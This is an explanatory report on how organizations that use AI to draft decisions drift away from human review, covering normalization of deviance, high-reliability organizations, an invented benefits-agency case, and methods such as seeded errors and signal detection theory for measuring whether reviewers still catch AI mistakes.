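# Countermeasures against drift in organizations that deploy AI systems

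## What is organizational drift, and why does using AI invite it?

Organizational drift is the gradual movement of an organization's practice away from the safeguards it set for itself, in steps that each seem reasonable at the time. Safety researchers developed the idea to explain accidents in heavily regulated industries such as spaceflight, airlines and shipping, where investigators often found a long run of small decisions that had looked sensible, rather than the one enormous mistake they were looking for. The idea now applies to many more organizations, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies that use AI systems to draft decisions for employees to check. This check, known as human review, takes time every day and on most days turns up very little.

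### Three accounts of drift

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described an organization's daily work as moving within a space with three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and accidents. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers' efforts to cut costs and workers' efforts to reduce their workload both push the work toward the accident boundary, the only one nobody can see. It is hidden because hazardous operations usually have several overlapping safeguards. When one lapses the others still hold, so the lapse "has no immediate, visible effect". One department's remaining safety margin also depends on how far other departments have already reduced theirs. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, after people in charge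 of cargo, passengers, scheduling and harbor design had each economized a little without seeing what the others were doing.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a safety organization comes to accept a known fault. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. Engineers had found erosion on the seals in 14 of the previous 24 missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. Her later chapter in *System Effects* compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and describes why the warnings alarmed no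 one. Some warnings were mixed, with a damaged flight followed by a clean one, which suggested that the last fix had worked. Others looked like freak events. Eventually the damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA held a formal, adversarial review before each launch, but the reviewers depended on the project teams for their data, so they ratified the teams' conclusions. Staff had followed the rules, which convinced them they had done everything they could.

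Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher, calls this process "drift into failure". A clear example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw assembly in its tail wore out from lack of grease. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker recounts that the manufacturer originally recommended greasing the part every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985 and 1,000 by 1987, then rose to 1,200 and later 1,600. From 1996 the schedule called for greasing every eight months, which at Alaska meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Each extension was a modest step from the one before, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. Dekker puts much of the blame on lopsided feedback. An airline can immediately measure the money it saves by greasing less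 often, but nobody can measure how much safety it has given up, and each safe landing seems to confirm that the longer interval is safe.

The evidence for drift is detailed but mostly qualitative. Sedlar and colleagues found 33 papers that applied Vaughan's concept to high-risk industries, and most were conceptual pieces or case studies. Researchers also tend to choose cases that ended in disaster, so it is unclear how many organizations loosened their rules just as much and came to no harm. The same review describes one of the few quantitative studies, a count of shuttle anomalies by Dillon and colleagues. Reports of anomalies declined before both shuttle disasters, probably because staff had stopped regarding them as worth reporting. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. This shows that the theory is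 coherent, but not that real organizations behave this way.

*Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of online course notes, also collects serious objections to the word "drift" itself. Dekker points out that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel holds that variation in how people work is "normally a drift to success", because people are learning to handle situations that the rulebook did not foresee. Both are surely right about many workplaces. Some safeguards waste time, and an organization improves by dropping them. But people inside the organization can't tell whether they have dropped a useless check or a vital one until somebody measures the errors that get through. Alaska Airlines did not even require its mechanics to record the wear they found.

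### Why AI invites the same movement

AI review closely fits Rasmussen's account. The system's output is usually right, and checking it properly can take nearly as long as doing the work unaided, which cancels much of the savings that justified buying the system. A skipped check also leaves no trace. Suppose 96 of every 100 decisions an AI system drafts are correct. An employee who approves ten drafts unread has about a two-in-three chance that all ten are correct. If one is wrong, the mistake may not surface until months later in another office, if at all.

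Psychologists studied how people rely on automation long before current AI systems existed. Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely because it seems reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, as they do in most offices. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

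That counts against the cheapest remedy, which is to train everyone and remind them to stay alert. Reviewers may still be useful, since the review leaves open the possibility that changing their workload or how work reaches them would help. The experiments also predate AI systems that write fluent reasons for their conclusions, which could make errors easier to spot or easier to accept. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported in the trade newspaper American Banker that bank leaders were starting to worry about inattentive staff missing the mistakes of models that are mostly right.

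The order in which a reviewer sees things also matters, because a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out how to calculate the share of cases in which an error escapes both a drafter and a checker. It does this for AI in software work, but the same arithmetic applies to any such pair. If the two fail independently, the share is the drafter's average error rate multiplied by the checker's average miss rate. If they tend to fail on the same cases, it is that product plus a covariance term, which measures how far the cases that are difficult for the drafter are also difficult for the checker. When the reviewer has seen the AI's verdict first, multiplying the two rates will therefore make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

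Sedlar and colleagues describe another trap, in which people often treat a new protective measure as the solution to a problem when it is only a backstop, and then relax their earlier precautions. In an office with both an AI system and a human reviewer, managers can come to trust the system because a person checks it, while the reviewer checks lightly because the system is good.

### What a deployer controls

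This report concerns deployers, which use AI systems in their own work, rather than providers (or developers), which build or sell them. Drift threatens both. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that companies at the frontier of AI development already show the pattern that preceded the Challenger disaster: pressure to ship, false comfort from past success, warnings that get lost between departments, and outside oversight that has lost its independence. They warn that a company can complete every safety process and still drift. Their argument rests on analogy with three famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

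A provider chooses the training data, trains the model, tests it before release and decides when to update it. A deployer normally does none of this. If it discovers that the system misreads a certain kind of document, it can complain to the provider, send those documents to a person, or stop using the system, but it cannot retrain the model. It controls everything around the model: which tasks the system gets, how many people review the output and for how long, what those people see first, how the work gets done when the system is down, and whether to keep using it. These choices are also under the most pressure from cost and workload. A deployer also has to accept updates it did not choose, so a good record with last year's version is weaker evidence about this year's. But it has the case files, so it can find out which decisions were wrong if it is willing to pay for the work.

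### A benefits agency over eighteen months

In an invented example, a regional benefits agency receives 2,000 applications a week and employs 40 caseworkers. It buys an AI system that reads each application and drafts an eligibility decision, which a caseworker must approve before it goes out. The agency starts carefully. Caseworkers read the file before they open the draft, and have about 45 minutes per case. A second officer rechecks one decision in ten. Each team works without the system for one day every quarter. Senior management has authorized a twelve-month pilot for new claims only.

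In month three a backlog builds up, and a team leader lets caseworkers open the draft first, because it contains a summary of the file. By month six caseworkers are correcting 32 drafts a week, down from 72. Managers conclude that the system has improved and have the second officer check one decision in thirty instead of one in ten. In fact the system has been wrong in 4 percent of cases throughout, or 80 drafts a week. Caseworkers used to miss one wrong draft in ten and now miss six in ten, so the agency now issues 48 wrong decisions a week, up from 8. Nobody at the agency knows either figure, because they see only the number of corrections, which would also have fallen if the system had improved.

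By month nine, ten caseworkers have left and the agency, short of money, does not replace them, which cuts the time per case to 34 minutes. The quarterly day without the system falls in a busy week, so managers cancel it. They cancel the next one too, and after that nobody schedules it. The pilot continues past month twelve without anyone deciding whether it should. In month fifteen, the agency extends the system to renewals and lets caseworkers approve them in batches when the system marks them as routine. These changes fit Ghanem's description of automation in software, where each step "looks like a modest extension of the last".

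Several caseworkers notice that the system averages seasonal workers' income over the wrong months and turns down people who qualify. They correct the drafts they catch but don't report the error, because reporting it takes longer than fixing a draft. In month sixteen one of them raises it with the team leader, who points out that hardly any seasonal workers have appealed and asks for proof, which the caseworker doesn't have. The engineers who worried about the cold on the eve of the Challenger launch were also asked for data they didn't have. At month eighteen the director accurately reports that the backlog has gone and complaints are flat, but many of the people the agency wrongly refused didn't complain because they assumed the refusal was correct.

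Nobody in this story was lazy or dishonest, and most of the individual decisions would survive an audit.

### Where each countermeasure should cut in

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt and use them up, and thought that safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps pushing them. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practice working near it. Most of the countermeasures below are attempts at some version of this, and several come from high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. All of them take time and usually turn up nothing dramatic, so the pressures that wore down the agency's original safeguards will act on them too.

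| Step in the agency's drift | Countermeasure | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers read the draft first and catch fewer errors | Seeded errors (known mistakes planted in the work) and re-baselining (measuring reviewers again at set intervals) | Reveal that review has weakened, and prompt managers to restore it |
| Managers cut the second officer's sample | A test that any proposal to remove a human check must pass | Require evidence about missed errors before the cut |
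| Managers cancel the days without the system | Manual-operation exercises and a practice floor (a minimum amount of recent unaided work) | Keep staff able to judge a case, and to run the service, without the AI |
| The agency leaves posts empty and adds batch approval | An independent challenge function, outside the chain of command that benefits from the AI | Give someone with no stake in the backlog the power to question or block the change |
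| The team leader asks for proof and the concern dies | A dissent channel | Carry the objection to someone above the team leader, who must answer it |
| Caseworkers quietly fix the seasonal-income error | Near-miss reporting, under a policy that does not punish honest mistakes | Turn scattered corrections into a visible pattern |
| The pilot runs past its twelve months | A sunset clause (the authorization ends unless someone renews it) | Force a decision, with the evidence on the table |

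The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on deployers of certain AI systems, including human oversight. These duties should set a minimum level of review that an agency must legally maintain, even as its backlog grows.

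## What can high-reliability organizations teach, and how good is the evidence?

If high-reliability organizations have found a way to stop their safeguards from slipping, an office that uses AI could copy it. Researchers have studied these organizations since the mid-1980s, and hospitals have tried to imitate them for about two decades. Researchers have described them in detail, but there is much less evidence that copying them prevents harm.

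### What the Berkeley researchers saw

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began by studying three organizations: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) described the puzzle that these organizations were far more reliable than organization theory allowed. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because the researchers didn't yet know enough to ask good questions. They relied on intensive case studies instead.

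*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that on aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone first. Officers might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often praised them in public when they were right. Roberts adds that decisions followed rank during routine work, but when the pace picked up, they moved to whoever knew most.

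Training never stopped, because almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so and nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover helped, because newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. They also saw that when the Navy economized by cutting one ship's training before deployment by two weeks, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, which visibly increased the risks to people and equipment.

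Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the project early on, helped turn such observations into a general theory. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, traced reliability to "collective mindfulness", a shared habit of looking for small signs of trouble. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's five principles, each with a practice that puts it to work, are:

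- Preoccupation with failure: people treat a near miss as a warning, rather than as proof that the system works. Hospitals circulate accounts of "good catches" so that other wards can learn from them.
- Reluctance to simplify: people distrust the first explanation. After an error, a team carries out a root cause analysis, which looks beyond the person who made the mistake.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers know how the work is going today. Some hospital leaders walk the wards daily.
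- Commitment to resilience: staff prepare to contain failures that nobody predicted, for example by rehearsing emergencies in a simulator.
- Deference to expertise: the person who knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank. The sailor who can halt flights is the standard example.

### Can good organization prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already given reasons to doubt it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Backups don't solve the problem, because they add more parts. Good management can't solve it either, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly. The carrier crews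 seemed able to switch between the two, which partly answers that last point.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on US nuclear forces, which had many backups, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a series of serious near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at an air base in Wisconsin, so it sent the crews of nuclear-armed fighters there to their planes to take off. Someone had to drive out to the runway to stop them. Defenders of the high-reliability view can point out that no nuclear weapon ever went off by accident, but Sagan attributed much of that to luck.

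Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (*Organization Studies*, 2009) criticize both camps. They argue that the Berkeley sites were unusually stable and tightly controlled, which makes them poor models for organizations whose technology keeps changing. The turnover on carriers only partly answers this objection. Rochlin and colleagues noted that air traffic control and the electric utility depended on stable tasks and teams, and even the Navy generally changed a procedure only after some unit had shown in the field that the new one was better. The work on carriers changed slowly even though the people kept changing. An office that uses AI may have the opposite problem, with the same staff but a different model every few months.

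Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog essay, offers a more practical reply to Perrow: looking for changes that make accidents rarer and less severe, whether or not anyone can eliminate them. That seems the right aim for most offices. Offices are also less tightly coupled than a reactor, since a benefits decision can usually wait a day while somebody looks into it. An agency loses some of that protection when it approves cases in batches and pays them automatically.

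### The trouble with studying only the winners

Roberts concedes that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick organizations they believe to be reliable and then look for what those organizations do. Suppose 100 identical organizations each have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident every year. About 60 of them will get through a decade without one. A researcher who visits only those 60 may find that they all hold a safety briefing every morning, without learning that the other 40 do too.

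Even an organization that really is safer than its peers has habits that contribute nothing to its safety. Roberts retells an old army story, probably invented, about an artillery crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a First World War veteran saw the drill and said the man was holding the horses. The Berkeley researchers knew little of their sites' history, so they could not easily tell which practices were safeguards and which were leftover habits.

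The high-reliability researchers also studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones. Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. Roberts lists that explosion as an example of an organization failing to operate reliably.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals offered a better test, because researchers could measure harm before and after a hospital adopted the principles. Programs typically combine error-prevention training, coaching for leaders, daily safety briefings and closer investigation of mistakes. They can be expensive. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 in 2007 to 33 in 2012, and the budget for that work rose from $690,000 to $3.3 million.

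In a 2019 review, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Evidence Synthesis Program reported that serious safety events, in which a lapse in care badly harms a patient, fell by 55 to 100 percent after the four most comprehensive high-reliability programs began. But none of the studies followed a comparison group over the same period, so other improvements, such as electronic records, could explain some of the drop. All four programs had also hired the same consultant, and many of the hospitals studied were already strong performers. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

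Studies of more hospitals found smaller effects. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-year study of 32 children's hospitals where serious safety events fell by 32 percent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. That study had no comparison group either. When researchers later studied 99 hospitals in the same network and adjusted for existing trends, they found improvement in only three of eight types of harm.

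Other researchers have asked whether hospitals and nursing units that follow the principles more closely do less harm. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) cites a study of nursing units in which each extra point on a seven-point scale of high-reliability practice was associated with 25 percent fewer medication errors and 37 percent fewer falls. These differences are large, but they may arise because well-run units are better at everything. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 children's hospitals and found no clear link between a hospital's overall high-reliability score and harm (odds ratio 0.91, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). Each extra point for safety culture was associated with 37 percent lower odds of being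 in a worse quartile for harm. But this was the only one of four scores to show a link, the sample was small, and the hospitals had graded themselves.

The most informative evidence comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the VA's hospitals and piloted a high-reliability program at the Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri from 2016 to 2018. Staff reports of minor incidents rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while potentially serious incidents fell from 104 to 42. Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues (2022), in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care*, found that death and complication rates improved compared with the rest of the system, but the rate of serious safety events did not. The improvement was immediate, which is surprisingly fast for a program meant to change a hospital's culture.

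*Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) then evaluated the program at 139 facilities, comparing the 18 that started in 2019 with all the others. Survey scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points in the early group and 3.25 in the others, and the early group reported more incidents. The groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events. The VA had picked the first 18 partly because they already had good safety records and committed leaders, which biases the comparison in the program's favor. But the other facilities started the program in 2020 or 2021, which would hide some of its effect.

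Less serious harm rose slightly in the early group and fell elsewhere. Morales and colleagues suggest that staff had become better at detecting and reporting it. That is plausible, but if a better safety culture can raise reported harm, a fall in reported harm isn't good evidence of safety. The benefits agency in the earlier example made that mistake when it took fewer corrections as a sign of a better system.

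Morales and colleagues conclude that the principles improve patient safety, which seems too generous because they found only 11 studies and did not grade the quality of those studies. They also say in one passage that the Truman pilot reduced serious events, although their table lists no change. Fricke, Galligan and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* that only two studies met their criteria. The safest reading is that these programs get staff to report more and to feel better about the safety culture. Nobody has shown that they prevent the worst harm, though such harm is rare enough that a real effect would be hard to detect.

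Organizations can also keep the high-reliability label without following the principles closely. Vogus and colleagues report that in one survey of 46 children's hospitals already committed to the principles, 80 percent rated themselves as "approaching high reliability", the top level on the scale. They also describe a Canadian hospital that aimed its program mostly at nurses and made little use of deference to expertise, the principle that would have required senior people to give way. Weick has complained that once organizations earn the label, they feel free to move on to other things. An office that uses AI would do better to borrow single practices and measure each one than to adopt all of them together.

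### What differs for organizations that use AI

Rochlin's defining conditions for a high-reliability organization, which Roberts reprints, show how much an ordinary office differs from an aircraft carrier. A high-reliability organization can't easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and people notice and complain almost immediately when its performance slips. The benefits agency, by contrast, traded accuracy for speed for most of eighteen months, and nobody complained.

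The AI system can also change without the office doing anything. Missy Cummings, an engineer quoted in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), calls maintenance an overlooked risk, because AI needs continuous updating and a system that works in one setting may fail in another. An office may get a new model overnight and run it at full volume the next morning. It could instead follow the example of Navy carrier crews, who spend weeks after a refit handling single aircraft before gradually adding more. After each update, the office could check a small number of cases thoroughly before sending the rest through.

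A model can also repeat the same error many times. A sailor's mistake on deck endangers the aircraft and people nearby, but a model that misreads seasonal income can do so in thousands of files, and in every other agency that uses it. Repetition makes such faults easier to find. If a fault affects 1 file in 100, a random sample of 300 files has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example. An agency can also usually reverse a wrong decision, so it can run experiments that would be too risky for a reactor crew.

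Commercial firms also have less spare time for training than an aircraft carrier, which Rochlin and colleagues compared to "one gigantic school". A firm pays for every hour its staff spend practicing, and its competitors may not train theirs. Managers will find training harder to justify as the AI becomes more accurate, even though complacency then makes it more necessary.

### Grades of evidence

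Researchers have tested few countermeasures in offices that use AI, so most of the evidence in the following sections comes from other kinds of work. The table lists five grades of evidence, from strongest to weakest, based on how researchers studied a practice, not on how closely the setting resembles an office with AI. A benefits agency may therefore learn less from a randomized trial with pilots in a simulator than from a before-and-after comparison at another agency.

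The VA reviewers thought randomized trials impractical for entire high-reliability programs, which have too many components. Single practices are much easier to test. For example, an agency could randomly assign some caseworkers to read the file before the AI's draft, then count the errors each group misses.

| Grade | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Assign people or sites to a practice by lot and compare the results | The setting may be artificial, or the trial too short to show drift |
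| Before-and-after comparison | Measure results before and after an organization adopts a practice, ideally alongside others that have not adopted it | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Observational association | Compare places that follow a practice closely with places that don't | The places may differ in other ways |
| Case study | Examine one organization or event in depth | Nobody can tell how typical it is, or which feature mattered |
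| Proposal | Argue that a practice should work, without measuring it | The argument may be wrong |

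## How can an organization tell whether its reviewers still catch errors?

Caseworkers at the benefits agency were missing more of the AI's errors, but managers saw corrections fall and concluded that the AI had improved. The only figure they had, 32 corrections a week, was consistent with that conclusion. If caseworkers had still been catching nine wrong drafts in ten, the system would have been producing only about 36 wrong drafts a week. The number of corrections is the number of errors multiplied by the share that reviewers catch, so managers can't tell from corrections alone which of the two has changed.

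### What the routine figures leave open

The approval rate is no better, since it is just the share of decisions that reviewers didn't override. It also combines very different kinds of approval. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs one candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because an automated score was low. A log of human decisions would record both in the same way.

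Review times are ambiguous too, because people speed up both when they get better at a job and when they stop doing it properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests several patterns employers could watch for, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| What managers see | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override the AI less often | The AI makes fewer errors | Reviewers defer to it |
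| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have learned where to look | Reviewers skim |
| Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | The AI lays out hard cases clearly | Every case gets the same glance |
| Reviewers rarely ask for more information, even when the stakes are high | The draft already contains the evidence | Reviewers have stopped asking questions |

These signs are easy to collect and can show where to look more closely. Occasionally one is conclusive. For example, a caseworker who approves a 40-page file in nine seconds has not read it. But a long review doesn't prove that the file was read, because the caseworker may have left it open while doing something else.

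An organization can also look for errors that its reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers record whether they found each defect during review, after review, or once the work was in use. A deployer could keep the same record, but it would contain only the errors that somebody noticed, and many of the people the benefits agency wrongly refused never appealed. Rechecking a random sample of approved decisions avoids that problem and is probably the best routine measure, but it is slow. If 4 percent of drafts are wrong, an officer has to rework about 2,500 files to find 100 wrong drafts, which takes nearly 1,900 hours at 45 minutes a file.

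### Re-baselining, step by step

Planting the errors is faster, because the testers already know where they are and only need to count the ones that get through. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out a test of this kind as part of a model of how much unaided skill an organization should hold in reserve. At the benefits agency, it could work like this:

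1. Name the error. The agency might choose drafts that average a seasonal worker's income over the wrong months. It should also settle in advance what counts as catching one. Correcting the draft counts, and so does sending it to a specialist, but approving it with a query in the notes does not.
2. Plant it. Officers take cases whose correct answer they have already established independently, put the error into some of the drafts and leave the others correct. All of them go into the ordinary queue at the ordinary pace, with nothing to mark them. Nobody should see the same case twice. Each test should draw at random from the same pool of cases, or a harder batch will look like worse reviewing.
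3. Score both kinds of mistake. A miss is a planted error that the caseworker approves, and a false alarm is a correct draft that the caseworker changes or sends back. Without the second count, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect.
4. Compare the result with the first baseline, from the time when caseworkers still read the file before the draft. Comparing it only with the previous test repeats the mistake that Alaska Airlines made with its greasing intervals. A catch rate that slips by three points a quarter never falls far between tests, but after two years it is down 24 points.
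5. Act, and then test again. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed plants should trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. Retraining alone looks like a weak remedy, given the evidence that training does not prevent automation bias. The agency would probably do better to restore what it had taken away, starting with reading the file first, and then see whether the catch rate recovers.

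### Separating ability from caution

Suppose caseworkers in the first test catch 80 percent of the planted seasonal-income errors, which are harder to spot than most, and wrongly challenge 5 percent of the correct drafts. Six months later, they catch 60 percent and still wrongly challenge 5 percent. They may have become worse at telling good drafts from bad ones, or they may be just as able but more reluctant to challenge a draft, perhaps because they have a backlog and challenges take time.

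Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two with a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50 percent) is 0, z(80 percent) is 0.842 and z(5 percent) is −1.645. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. The caseworkers' d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or 2.49, at the first test and 0.253 + 1.645, or 1.90, at the second.

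If the reviewers had only become more cautious about challenging drafts, they would have raised fewer false alarms as well as caught fewer errors. Reviewers who caught only 60 percent of errors with an unchanged d′ of 2.49 would wrongly challenge about 1.3 percent of correct drafts. The agency's diagnosis therefore depends on whether the false-alarm rate is 5 percent or closer to 1 percent, a difference of about four drafts in a test with 100 correct ones.

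This is why the number of correct drafts matters so much. The standard approximation for the sampling variance of d′ is

H(1 − H) / (N₁ · φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N₂ · φ(z(F))²)

where H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flawed and correct drafts, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. With 100 of each, the first test has a variance of 0.020 from the flawed drafts and 0.045 from the correct ones. The second has 0.016 and 0.045. The four figures add up to about 0.126, and the square root of that, 0.35, is the standard error of the difference between the tests. The measured drop in d′ is 0.59, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 1.28, and the agency can't be sure that sensitivity has declined at all. If each test has 400 correct drafts instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.24 and the interval runs from 0.11 to 1.06,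 which excludes zero.

The larger test need not take much more work. In its careful early months, the agency had a second officer recheck one decision in ten, or 200 a week. Two weeks of those rechecks would supply nearly all the correct drafts it needed for the test.

The agency should not wait for the larger test before acting. The fall in hits alone, from 80 to 60 out of 100, is about three standard errors, so the caseworkers are almost certainly letting more errors through. The harm to applicants is the same whatever the reason, but d′ gives a clue about the remedy.

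d′ can change even when a reviewer's skill has not. If a caseworker starts approving a quarter of the drafts unread but reads the rest as well as before, hits fall from 80 to 60 percent, false alarms fall from 5 to 3.75 percent, and d′ drops to 2.03. The index also assumes that flawed and clean cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that this assumption does not hold in baggage screening and recommends a related index, dₐ, that allows for unequal variation. With the unequal variation that researchers have found there, d′ rises when screeners merely become more cautious. Nobody knows how far this applies to benefits files, so an organization should keep the raw hit and false-alarm rates next to any index it calculates.

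### Two decades of planted guns

Airports have run this kind of test for at least twenty years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag further.

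In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups or getting a first impression. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, testing experts recommend at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on which half-year was analysed.

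The required number of images rose over time because more screeners approached a perfect score, which left less to distinguish them. By the last half-year, it took 189 images to reach even 0.7, and more than half the screeners did not see that many. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. The benefits agency's problem can therefore recur in the test of the screeners, because managers can believe that their staff are improving when the test has only become easier. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90 percent.

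They also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50 percent higher odds of catching the real item. This is decent evidence that the scores reflect screeners' ability to catch real items, but it comes from one airport, and an earlier study by other researchers found such a link in only one of two sets of data. Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a 90 percent score does not mean that they would stop 90 percent of weapons. The scores are better for comparing people or years than for estimating how much gets through. The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms, so nobody could calculate d′.

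An office would struggle to score its reviewers individually. Each of the agency's 40 caseworkers handles about 50 files a week. If 2 percent of those files were planted tests, each caseworker would see one a week and would need about two years to reach 100. Together, the 40 caseworkers would see 100 in two and a half weeks. An office of this size can quickly measure how well its review works as a whole, but it will rarely have enough evidence to rank its staff.

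### Why people miss rare errors

Airports also plant images to keep screeners alert, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In laboratory experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarized in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers who rarely find anything report fewer targets, real or imagined, and decide sooner that there is nothing there. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image.

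Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the service had missed in its daily work. An organization that tests its reviewers in a training room, on files half of which contain errors, will therefore overestimate the share of errors they catch in their normal work.

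A good AI system's errors are similarly rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent. If reviewers miss more errors as errors become rarer, improving the system may prevent fewer wrong decisions than expected. Suppose that the benefits agency's system improved from 80 wrong drafts a week to 40, and the caseworkers' miss rate rose from 10 to 20 percent as a result. Eight wrong decisions would still go out every week. The laboratory percentages may not apply here, however, because reading a file differs from searching an image. A caseworker can't see that an income is miscalculated without doing the sum.

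There is only weak evidence that planting errors improves detection by making errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies in the laboratory, including adding common targets to help people notice the rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) considers threat image projection an effective way to keep screeners vigilant, but that is the agency's judgment of its own program. An office should plant errors to measure how well its review is working, without relying on them to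 make reviewers more alert.

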